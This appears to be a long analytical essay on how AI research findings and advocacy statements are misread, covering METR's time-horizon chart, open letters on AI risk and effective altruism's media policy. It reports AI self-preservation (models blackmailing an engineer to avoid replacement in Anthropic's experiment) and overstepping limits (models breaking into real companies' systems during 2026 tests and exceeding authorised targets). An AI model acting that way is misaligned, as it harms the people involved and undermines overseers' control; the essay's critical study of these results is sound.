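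Both articles also say that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The 2025 paper's main result was a doubling time of seven months, with a possible acceleration since 2024. The articles may be referring to a later version of the chart, but the difference is large. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 11, and a four-month one multiplies it by 64.

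### What people took from the chart

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) calls the chart "a Rorschach test for AI". Technology enthusiasts have used it to argue that AGI is close, and safety advocates have used it to argue that catastrophe is approaching. Chief executives have changed their strategies because AI might eventually replace whole departments. The chart doesn't measure jobs or the chance of an AI takeover.

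In February 2026 Grace Huckins of MIT Technology Review called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI". Derek Thompson, a journalist who later wrote about the misunderstandings, quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR as telling Huckins that people were "reading too much into the graph" in several ways.

Some misreadings consist of a single phrase. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI is "getting twice as good" about every seven months. But doubling the time horizon doesn't double the work people can hand over, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take longer to fix. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method correctly, but also says that a model's score is based on the longest task it can complete. By that rule, o3 would have scored more than four hours, not 110 minutes.

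The condition most often dropped was the word "software". In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that people on social media claimed the findings applied to tasks in general, though the paper did not. METR was partly responsible, since it announced the work in March 2025 as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, although the paper's title now includes "Software".

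Writers can reasonably draw broader conclusions from the chart if they show the extra steps. Todd, for instance, argues that AI has not yet automated most office work because jobs involve coordination, long projects and working out what needs doing. He thinks the trend suggests this is about to change. Readers can dispute that inference without disputing METR's data.

### Is the measure itself at fault?

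Some critics think the chart is misleading even when people read it correctly. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that the people tested were an "exceedingly small, biased sample" drawn from METR's own peers. It says METR was open about the first problem but less open about the second. In Huckins's article, the AI researcher Inioluwa Deborah Raji questioned the assumption that a task is harder because it takes longer.

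*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Tasks that took people longer were generally harder for AI, but between 2 and 30 minutes the extra time made almost no difference. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold jumps that look the same on the chart.

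The trend has survived reanalysis better than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that the analysis could not rule out and that might change the trend.

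Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does their employees' actual work. He finds that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is strong evidence against treating the horizon as a measure of ordinary research work. It does not show that METR measured its own tasks badly, because other people made the extrapolations using a separate index of AI ability.

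### The blackmail experiment

A time horizon is at least reported with a unit, but the most famous safety test of 2025 produced a story that spread further than the test's percentages.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a safety report that described a test in which the model played an office assistant at a fictional company. The model had access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Its instructions were to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails said that the new AI shared the model's values, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs.

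According to the same passage of the report, Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

A month later, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, extended the work to 16 models from several companies. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 80%. The researchers said they had seen no such behaviour in real use. They also warned that they had forced a choice between failure and harm, and that putting all the important facts so close together might have made blackmail an obvious next step.

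The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, and the result is hard to retell simply. The model blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This suggests that artificial tests may understate the danger. But the two groups were defined by the model's own conclusions, so their runs may have differed in other ways too.

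TechCrunch's headline said that the model "turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline", which sounds as if this had happened to Anthropic's engineers. The BBC's headline, "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", keeps the threat of removal but omits the invented company and the lack of alternatives. The BBC's article did mention the forced choice, and TechCrunch's said that the company was fictional. As with Christiano's 50%, people who read past the headline got a much better account.

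The 96% figure is the chance of blackmail in this scenario, but quoted without the scenario, it sounds like the model's general tendency. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten million office tasks contained the same ingredients and that the model behaved as it did in the test. It would then attempt blackmail about once in ten million tasks. That rate is far below 96%, but a company whose model handled a billion office tasks could expect nearly a hundred attempts.

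Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute soon criticised the wider field in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared studies of AI "scheming" (covertly pursuing goals that developers did not intend) with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argued that the ape researchers had relied too much on anecdotes, attributed human traits to the animals too readily and lacked a strong theory, and that people studying scheming risked the same mistakes.

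The blackmail study is stronger evidence than an anecdote because Lynch and colleagues ran each scenario many times and compared several models and conditions. But hundreds of runs of one scenario are still mostly evidence about that scenario. The retellings are more anecdotal, since they often reduced the experiment to a single AI that wanted to survive.

### When the systems were real

The blackmail experiment involved no real engineer who could be harmed, but in the incidents of 2026, AI models entered the systems of real organisations during tests.

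Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September, and examined them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic did not consider this a complete excuse, and judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which exclude a separate one that UK government testers reported.

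Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered companies' systems during tests. CNN's short headline, "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing" (August 2026), includes the test setting. The Indian Express called Google's case the "first known breakout by Google's AI" (September 2026). "Breakout" suggests that a model escaped from confinement, perhaps because it wanted to be free. In Anthropic's cases, human error had already caused the confinement to fail, and the models were pursuing their assigned task. Google's case may have been different, so Anthropic's findings don't show that the headline was wrong, but readers who applied the word to all the incidents would misunderstand at least four of them.

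In *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender blame inadequate security for the hacking incidents and argue that talk of a "rogue model" shifts blame from the company to its product. This is a good objection to headlines that mention only the AI. But an account that mentions only the misconfiguration is just as incomplete, because it explains how the models could reach real systems but not why they carried on despite signs that the systems were real.

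### Can "only a test" be a distortion?

Calling the blackmail result "only a test" is accurate in that nobody was blackmailed, but misleading if it implies that the result can be ignored. Developers run such tests to find dangerous behaviour before it harms anyone, so the absence of a victim is not evidence of safety. As with a crash test that uses a dummy, the result still matters, but how much depends on how closely the test resembled real conditions.

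The phrase "only a test" is worse when applied to the 2026 incidents, because the models entered the systems of real organisations during the test. "It thought it was only a test" is a better defence, since the testers had said so, but it leaves out Anthropic's finding that the models discounted evidence to the contrary.

People also tend to remember that a test was artificial when its result is alarming and forget it when the result is reassuring. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes an evaluation informed by an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which has investigated the agents' behaviour, calls it a hacking incident. The evaluation tests whether a model oversteps its limits when given a very hard or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

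This is a large improvement, but both figures have conditions. OpenAI measured the 48% without the safeguards it uses in its products, so customers may have seen a very different rate. A score of zero does not mean the behaviour is impossible. A model that passes 100 independent trials could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, because at that rate it would have about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even this estimate assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the test.

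## How open letters merge the views of their signers

An open letter can have thousands of signers who want different things. A short text attracts signatures because people can accept it for different reasons, but readers often assume that every signer had the same reason.

A signature is some evidence of a person's reasons. Suppose the organisers of a letter calling for slower AI development invite 1,000 researchers to sign it. Of these, 200 mainly fear human extinction, and 90% of them sign. The other 800 mainly worry about something else, such as jobs or misinformation, and 30% of them sign. The letter has 420 signatures (180 + 240). Extinction is the main worry of 43% of the signers, compared with 20% of the people invited, but most signers still mainly worry about something else.

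### The pause letter

In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The letter collected more than 50,000 signatures in under two months. Critics concentrated on the institute's concern with existential risk. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, said that focusing on "hypothetical and long-term risks" distracted from the regulation needed immediately.

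For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signers of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 signers, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost nobody had much hope that the pause would happen. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", but valued the letter as a public statement by technology leaders that AI is too important to leave to the free market. Others wanted to get regulators' attention or give companies an excuse to be cautious.

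Some signers wanted nearly opposite things. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing. James Koppel, who works on software quality, thought that nobody could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4. He also thought that even a 1% chance of powerful AI wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build it.

In a summary for Communications of the ACM, Struckman and Kupiec wrote that many of the 37 interviewees "neither anticipated nor advocated for a pause" and were not mainly concerned about existential risk. The interviewees all believed that companies were developing and deploying advanced AI too fast. The longer paper also describes many of them as truly identifying with the call for a pause, so reporting that the signers did not want one would be another distortion.

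The study can't show how common each view was among the 50,000 signers. Struckman and Kupiec wrote it for a university course, and they admit to an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". About three-quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute, and they deliberately contacted extra signers from MIT. But one counterexample is enough to disprove the claim that every signer feared extinction, and they found several. The interviewees also read and approved the way the paper represented them, which newspapers rarely let the people they quote do.

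The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) had already addressed the disagreements. The institute's staff had written the letter after consulting AI experts and the heads of several non-profits, and the other signers first saw it when asked to sign. "Not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent – that's OK", the institute wrote. This is a reasonable answer for someone who would have preferred a pause of a different length. It is less convincing for Vardi, whose name lent authority to a text he mostly rejected, with no note to tell readers that he disagreed. The institute also admitted that some people had been added to the list falsely and maliciously before publication, so a few of the names were at first not evidence of those people's views.

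### One sentence on extinction

In May 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement. Its signers agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large-scale risks "such as pandemics and nuclear war". TIME reported that they included Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that the pause letter, by comparison, had little support from leaders of AI companies apart from Elon Musk.

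The short statement was easier for executives to sign because it did not call for any particular action. It also reveals more about its signers' reasons than the pause letter does, since extinction is the only concern it names. But it does not specify how likely extinction is, when it might happen, how AI would cause it or what making its prevention a priority would involve. People who put the risk at 1% this century and people who put it at 90% this decade could both sign. The signers could include someone who wants governments to halt AI development and someone who wants his own company to build superintelligence first because he trusts it more than its rivals.

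People can easily merge the pause letter and the extinction statement in memory. The sentence "The heads of the AI labs called for a pause because AI might kill everyone" combines the request in the pause letter with the reason and the famous names from the extinction statement, but no letter from 2023 supports the combined claim.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, more than 1,200 by the next, and 1,324 by a later count on Willison's blog. A week before publication, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

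According to the statement, AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. This might speed up development until nobody can understand or control the resulting systems, so society "may need the option to buy time". In the signers' view, competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. They therefore asked Washington to back international work on "technical and governance tools" with which the world could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, without asking for a slowdown now.

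Some signers did want a slowdown, though, and published comments show that views differed even among four OpenAI employees who signed the same sentence. Leo Gao wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Micah Carroll thought an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban might become urgent in the near future. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two who were more reserved. Dean Ball did not know "whether or when" a slowdown might be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan, and a researcher who posts as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping".

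The copy of the first day's list of signers in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) also includes Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, the two Anthropic researchers whose warnings newspapers merged in September.

Almost half of the first 1,134 signers worked at Anthropic (533), and nearly a quarter were anonymous (267). Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that about 4% of the employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed. The rest may have agreed, disagreed or never seen the letter, so "AI workers" in a headline does not necessarily mean "most AI workers".

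### Sorting the headlines

We can look at the following 22 headlines about the request to check whether the press turned this into a call to slow AI down immediately. Some come from The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, and from PULSE's *More Than 1,100 AI Workers Call for US to Pace Tech Growth* (2026), a page that collects coverage. We count reprints once.

- Four made it clear that the signers wanted a means of slowing or pacing AI. NBC News had "ask U.S. for tools to pace AI development". The others were SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) and an article by Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, whose headline ends with a request for help "building an AI slowdown plan".
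- Nine used "pace" or "pacing" but did not mention tools. They include Bloomberg's headline, which reappeared as The Star's *More than 1,100 AI workers call for US to pace tech growth* (2026), MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), GigaLaw's *OpenAI, Anthropic Ask U.S. Government to 'Deliberately Pace' AI Development* and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The other four are from Politico, The Information, The Hill and Yahoo Finance.
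- Six reported a request to slow AI down, without any condition. CNN's story ran as ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The others were WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026), the OECD's *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development* (2026), Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* and, on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *1100名AI巨头员工联名上书，要求美国放慢AI发展速度* (2026), which has the staff demanding that the US slow AI development.
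- Three described something else. Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* and a Yahoo Finance UK headline about "AI pacing rules" turned tools into regulation. Reuters wrote of a global effort "to manage risks", which is accurate but leaves out slowing down altogether.

About a quarter of the headlines left out the condition, and the most common choice was to repeat the letter's ambiguous word. The sample is not random and gives a trade publication the same weight as CNN, so the share of readers who saw a misleading headline could be much higher or lower.

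At least five of the six articles with misleading headlines gave the actual request, or something close to it, in the text. Notebookcheck restored "if necessary" directly below its headline, and the Chinese article did so in its first sentence. CNN's story quoted the passage about the option to buy time, but its opening sentence repeated the headline's mistake. CNN had some excuse, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just said in an interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", though that was his own remark and not the letter's request.

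SmarterX's headline also changed who was making the request. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, so GigaLaw could reasonably name them. But Meta declined to comment to CNN, and Google made only a general commitment to developing AI safely in its statement in the Chinese article.

A summary can be short and still include the condition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) presented the letter as part of the momentum for a pause or pacing mechanism. Three days later, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) explained in one sentence that the tools were for slowing development "if AI begins advancing beyond human control".

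Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network made the opposite mistake from CNN's when he told Nolan that the signers "don't want a pause". He had talked to many of them and may well be right about most, but his claim is hard to reconcile with Gao's comment.

### Strange company

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The organisers' newsletter, *AISN #86* (November 2026), reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

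These people could hardly have the same reasons. A safety researcher might sign because Anthropic is building the systems it warns about, and an accelerationist because they think the warnings are insincere. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, signed alongside the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that fears of AI destroying humanity were misplaced. Pinker's signature is good evidence of what he thinks of Anthropic but doesn't show that he has changed his mind about the risk of extinction. Even the shared verdict, "not a safe AI company", could mean either that Anthropic is worse than its rivals or that no company building such systems is safe.

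A signature is also a poor guide to what the signer will do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. In November the Center for AI Safety accused his company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns against, and criticised it for dropping, in February, its unilateral commitments to pause. Neither charge shows that he broke a promise made in July, because *Pacing the Frontier* did not commit any company to slow down and gave competition as the reason companies don't do so alone.

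### Is vagueness worth the misreadings?

Mowshowitz defends the vagueness of *Pacing the Frontier*, which he thinks is about as explicit as it could be without losing important signers. Asking for preparation lets people sign even if they think it is too early to act. "Pace" avoids the associations of "pause" and "shutdown", and leaving out extinction means nobody has to endorse a particular view of the danger.

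Nate Soares of MIRI objected to the wording clause by clause, in comments that Mowshowitz reproduces. The letter's first sentence says that AI could create a much better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares called that one way of describing a disagreement among experts over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, it would be closed immediately. He also suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of test environments, while signers meant machines that replace humanity.

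Mowshowitz agreed that this phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose". He preferred Soares's alternative, that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control", but thought the word "stop" would have driven away too many signers. He and Soares disagree about whether the additional signatures justified the ambiguity.

Some evidence supports Mowshowitz's side. Many headlines kept the word "pace", and Congressman Gottheimer endorsed the letter a week after its publication. But his endorsement, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026), also argued for "clear, mandatory rules", which the signers had not requested. He was entitled to make that argument, but anyone who knew the letter only through his endorsement could easily mistake it for a petition for regulation.

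A blunt text can also attract a broad group. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from left and right. This is only weak evidence against Mowshowitz's view, because most of the signatories were not criticizing their own employer's plans.

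The most avoidable problem is that *Pacing the Frontier* never states that its signers are not asking for a slowdown now. Readers have to infer it from "may need the option". A sentence saying so would probably have prevented the six misleading headlines, but it might have put off people like Gao, who already wanted a slowdown. The organisers instead published personal comments beside the names so that readers wouldn't have to guess what signers thought, but only 70 of the first 1,134 signers left one.

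## How organisations choose between nuance and reach

The organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* accepted an ambiguous text to get more signatures. Organisations face a similar choice whenever they explain a complicated position to outsiders, because the channels that reach the most people usually have the least room for conditions. Leaders of the effective altruism movement became wary of the mass media after some bad experiences, while MIRI decided to speak bluntly to the general public.

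### The fidelity model

In 2017 Kerry Vaughan of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences and online forum, argued that movements should choose channels by their fidelity, meaning how much of a message's meaning they preserve. Vaughan began with the telephone game, in which children whisper a message down a line until it turns into something else. More of the message would survive if they wrote it down, and all of it would if they forwarded it by email.

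Effective altruists have a slightly different problem, since a radio audience will usually hear the words correctly. Listeners miss the context, so they come away with an idea that resembles the original but isn't the same, such as that effective altruists care only about charities backed by randomised trials. Vaughan doubted that cleverer wording could prevent all such mistakes, and proposed judging each channel by four things:

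- **Breadth:** how many ideas you can explain
- **Depth:** how much nuance you can add to them
- **Environment:** whether people in that setting are likely to change their minds
- **Feedback:** whether you can adapt the message when people misunderstand it

A heated political argument on Twitter does badly on all four, and a long conversation does well.

None of this shows that fidelity matters more than reach, since a crude article might do more good than a perfect lecture if a thousand times as many people read it. Vaughan's case for caution therefore relied on a second model, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, which tracks how much people know about an idea and how favourably they feel towards it. If a crude article introduces people to the idea and puts them off, they may never come back for the full version. The movement could then grow quickly but end up with fewer members. The argument is strong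 only if many of those people would have liked the full version, which Vaughan assumed.

CEA moved away from mass media and towards books, podcasts, academic work and in-person meetings. Its *Models of Community Building* lists both models and concludes that the movement should make people more favourable to its ideas as well as more aware of them.

### Earning to give

Vaughan's main example was "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation launched by William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd in 2011, promoted the idea heavily. In *To save the world, don't get a job at a charity; go work on Wall Street*, MacAskill argued that charities have plenty of people but too little money.

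*Want to Give Back?* (2013), a summary of his argument by the radio programme The Takeaway, kept some of his reasoning: half of a high salary in finance could pay two charity workers, and whoever would otherwise have taken the job probably wouldn't have donated half their pay. But the summary began by presenting a job on Wall Street as the best way to make a difference, with no exception for people better suited to research or politics. The programme was hardly to blame for this, since his own title gave the same advice.

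Later in 2013 The Washington Post profiled several people who were earning to give. The article and a TED talk by the philosopher Peter Singer brought more than 10,000 visitors to 80,000 Hours' website in two weeks. The article reported that MacAskill and his colleague Toby Ord did not think earning to give was the best choice for most people. Yet 80,000 Hours found that one of the most common misunderstandings in the reaction was that the organisation considered it the best career for a typical person.

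80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* reports that even at an effective altruism conference in August 2014, many attendees still saw the organisation mainly as an advocate of earning to give. The organisation believed this misunderstanding had put off people who would otherwise have been interested in its advice.

In July 2015 MacAskill published a correction after asking four 80,000 Hours staff, himself included, what share of altruistic graduates should aim to earn to give in the long term. Their answers ranged from 10% to 20%. 80,000 Hours gave several reasons why people thought the figure was higher. It had led with earning to give as a marketing strategy, the idea was simpler and more memorable than its other advice, and journalists loved the controversy. MacAskill regretted that he hadn't realised he would have to push journalists away from the subject to give the public an accurate picture.

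He also admitted that 80,000 Hours used to believe that a large proportion of people should earn to give, so some of the public were repeating its old position rather than distorting its current one.

### Corrections lose their conditions too

MacAskill considered only graduates of good universities who were open to any career, and asked what more of them should do "on the margin", given what others were already doing. In the title of his post, he wrote only that "a small proportion of people" should earn to give long term. He added in a clarification that far too few altruistic people outside the movement seriously considered it. Someone who saw only the title might have concluded that 80,000 Hours now discouraged earning to give.

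Something like that seems to have happened to 80,000 Hours, which wrote in its review of 2020 that a post of this kind about earning to give had "created a much stronger meme than we intended".

By then 80,000 Hours had a similar problem with AI. An informal poll suggested that highly engaged effective altruists thought it valued AI careers two to five times more highly, relative to its other priorities for the long-term future, than it did. The organisation responded by giving more prominence to other careers and releasing a podcast episode that questioned the movement's focus on AI. It chose this over the obvious remedy, a post saying that most effective altruists should not work on AI, because it feared another overreaction. By July 2022 it thought its recent content had probably underemphasised AI.

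The 15% average was not the movement's position either. Wildeford (2015), in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn to give*, replied a month later that the right share for the movement was closer to 50%, and perhaps as high as 80%, though he wasn't confident in those figures. A journalist who wrote that "effective altruists think 15% of people should earn to give" would have presented four employees' rough guesses as the movement's doctrine.

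### Why the simple version won

*Memetic downside risks* (2020), which Michael Aird wrote for the research group Convergence Analysis, offers a general explanation. People copy ideas imperfectly and pass on some versions more than others, so ideas evolve. Aird expected them to drift in four directions:

- towards simplicity, because simple ideas are easier to remember and explain
- towards salience, because striking ideas attract attention, especially if they cause fear
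- towards usefulness, because people share what helps them
- towards *perceived* usefulness, because a treatment that "cures cancer" sounds more valuable than one that worked in a small trial

Ideas also change at random, as in the telephone game. A "memetic downside risk" is the chance that any of these changes will do unintended harm.

Earning to give fits the first two directions well. "Work on Wall Street and save the world" is shorter and more surprising than "consider many careers, of which this is one". In Aird's partly invented example about AI, a researcher gives a careful warning, and the newspaper versions that spread best predict extinction within 20 years, show a picture of the Terminator and omit the researcher's proposed solutions.

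Aird called many of his claims speculative and asked for better evidence. Almost any successful idea will look simple, striking or useful in hindsight, so the account would be easier to test if it could predict which of two versions will spread. Psychologists don't agree on the list of pressures either. Hills (2018), who also worked on the experiment about nuclear energy and food additives, argues that people favour information that is negative, social, predictive or consistent with what they already believe, but he does not list simplicity.

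Aird also treats the originator's version of an idea as the careful one and the public's as an altered version. But MacAskill's own headline was already simple and striking, so journalists had less to change than Aird suggests.

### What caution costs

Arepo (2022), in *Revisiting EA's media policy*, objected that if supporters avoid journalists, critics will supply more of the quotations. The objection came a few weeks after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. He was the best-known person earning to give, and 80,000 Hours had held him up as a positive example. News about effective altruism was suddenly almost all about him. Arepo, a long-standing member of the movement, argued that years of varied earlier coverage would have made Bankman-Fried a smaller part of its public image.

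Others in the movement made the same point about social media. If an organisation stays away because the format is crude, people there will still discuss it but will rely on someone else's account of what it believes.

Arepo's other main complaint was that CEA had based a long-lasting policy on anecdotes. The evidence in the discussion was also anecdotal, and it was mixed. Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that almost everyone he knew who had given interviews about the community regretted it, because journalists had twisted their words. Sebastian Schwiecker, who runs a German donation platform, had spoken to 20 or 30 journalists in three years and thought every resulting piece had done more good than harm. He suggested that his subject, mostly donations to help people alive today, was easier to explain.

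One of Arepo's examples of the drawbacks of CEA's policy was weaker than it looked. The residents of a Blackpool hotel for people working on effective altruism projects turned away a reporter from The Economist. He wrote his article anyway, noting that nobody there had been keen to talk and ending with a neighbour's complaint about noise. But Holly Morgan, who had refused the visit, replied to Arepo that she had relied mainly on her own experience of journalists and had been too exhausted to host one.

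The policy also changed more than its critics implied. Todd, speaking for himself, wrote that CEA had minimised media engagement from about 2017 to 2019 but became much more favourable to it from 2020. He still saw a case for keeping coverage low. Surveys suggested that most people who had heard of the movement had heard of it through the media, but that only about 5% of members had joined that way. The movement might therefore still gain about 95% of its recruits if it avoided the media, while making far fewer enemies.

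Arepo answered that people rarely know what influenced them. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 recruits credit the media. If a tenth of the other 950 joined partly because favourable coverage had prepared them, avoiding the media would mean losing 145 recruits, not 50. A survey that asks people how they joined can't show which figure is right.

### Which misunderstandings do harm

Vaughan later acknowledged that the original argument had not assessed the risks posed by different misunderstandings. People who hear a crude version of "give to charities that achieve a lot" might pick a less effective charity than the speaker intended, but they will probably do no damage. Vaughan therefore supported spreading that idea widely and worrying less about fidelity.

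Animal welfare may be another case where a distorted version did good. Arepo pointed out that the animal rights movement changed the philosophy of Singer's argument, and that campaigns to eat less meat diluted his advice to eat none. Both were failures by the standard of fidelity, but Arepo thought they had helped animals a great deal.

Careers advice is riskier. The argument that someone else would do your job if you didn't, which supported earning to give, also applies to jobs at charities. In *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours worried that an overly simple version of this argument had led some people to turn down jobs at excellent organisations. Some of its early content had also suggested that a harmful job was acceptable if it brought indirect benefits.

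An organisation choosing between a crude and a full version of its position has to estimate how many people will act on each, and how much good or harm they will do. Suppose an article persuades 1,000 people to follow the crude version, which does half as much good per person, while a conference persuades 100 people to follow the full one. The article does five times as much good. But if the crude version does harm, the conference is better, however many people read the article.

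### Did effective altruism have two messages?

A speaker can also mislead an audience without saying anything false. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, a discussion paper from the University of Antwerp, argues that effective altruism gave the public and its core members different messages. The public heard about malaria nets and global poverty, while core members were concerned from the start with AI and other existential risks, which Gleiberman describes as a transhumanist agenda.

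She observed the movement's online spaces for four years and based the paper on 4,836 texts. She argues that phrases such as "doing good" and "the most pressing problems" let newcomers and core members each hear what they expected. Newcomers, for example, took "impartiality" to mean that distance does not matter, so they should help poor people in other countries. Core members took it to mean mainly that time does not matter, so they should care about people who will live millions of years from now. In her view, the shared vocabulary gradually led recruits from one set of causes to the other.

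She has strong evidence that the emphasis differed. Nick Beckstead, who co-founded the first American chapter of the movement's pledge organisation, presented himself in the media as focused on poverty while writing a thesis about the far future. Jonas Vollmer, who helped run a fundraising organisation, wrote in 2018 that it prioritised causes concerned with the long-term future but that "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

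It is harder to show that the ambiguity was a strategy. Gleiberman calls the focus on AI "hidden in plain sight", because the leaders wrote about it openly, and 80,000 Hours had ranked AI among the most important problems since 2016. She doesn't doubt the leaders' sincerity. A speaker may begin with malaria nets because beginners understand them, which is how people teach most subjects. Vollmer's remark is the best evidence of a deliberate choice, but it concerns one organisation. Gleiberman also chose not to interview members, because she expected them to be less candid with her than they were online, so the paper doesn't include their response to the charge.

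Applying the fidelity model would not have revealed this problem. Everything a speaker said about malaria nets could be accurate and correctly understood without the audience learning what the speaker considered most important. The policy may even have made the problem worse, because if a movement saves its complicated ideas for conferences and long conversations, outsiders will mostly hear the simple ones.

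### MIRI's decision to be blunt

In 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy, communications and governance research ahead of technical alignment work. That May its communications manager, Gretta Duleba, explained its new approach to the public. MIRI wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide, because it believed that nothing less would stop misaligned AI from destroying humanity. More modestly, it also asked governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch" so that they could halt development later if they chose to.

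Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic. She gave three reasons for refusing:

1. Many other organisations already took the pragmatic approach. She wrote that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but gave "the watered-down version" in public, so nobody was filling the role of the candid speaker.
2. Audiences are numb to ordinary politics and can tell when someone is manipulating them.
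3. MIRI was asking for drastic measures, and only the full message would motivate people to take them.

If the first reason is true, the moderate statements were inaccurate. Someone who privately thinks AI will probably kill everyone but publicly says it "raises important safety questions" has misreported their own view. But Duleba gave no names or numbers, so readers have only MIRI's word for how common this was.

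The other two reasons are predictions about audiences, and she offered no data for either. People might instead dismiss an extreme demand and listen to a moderate one. Duleba acknowledged that MIRI was new to this work and had probably made some mistakes, and that it was hard to measure how well each channel worked.

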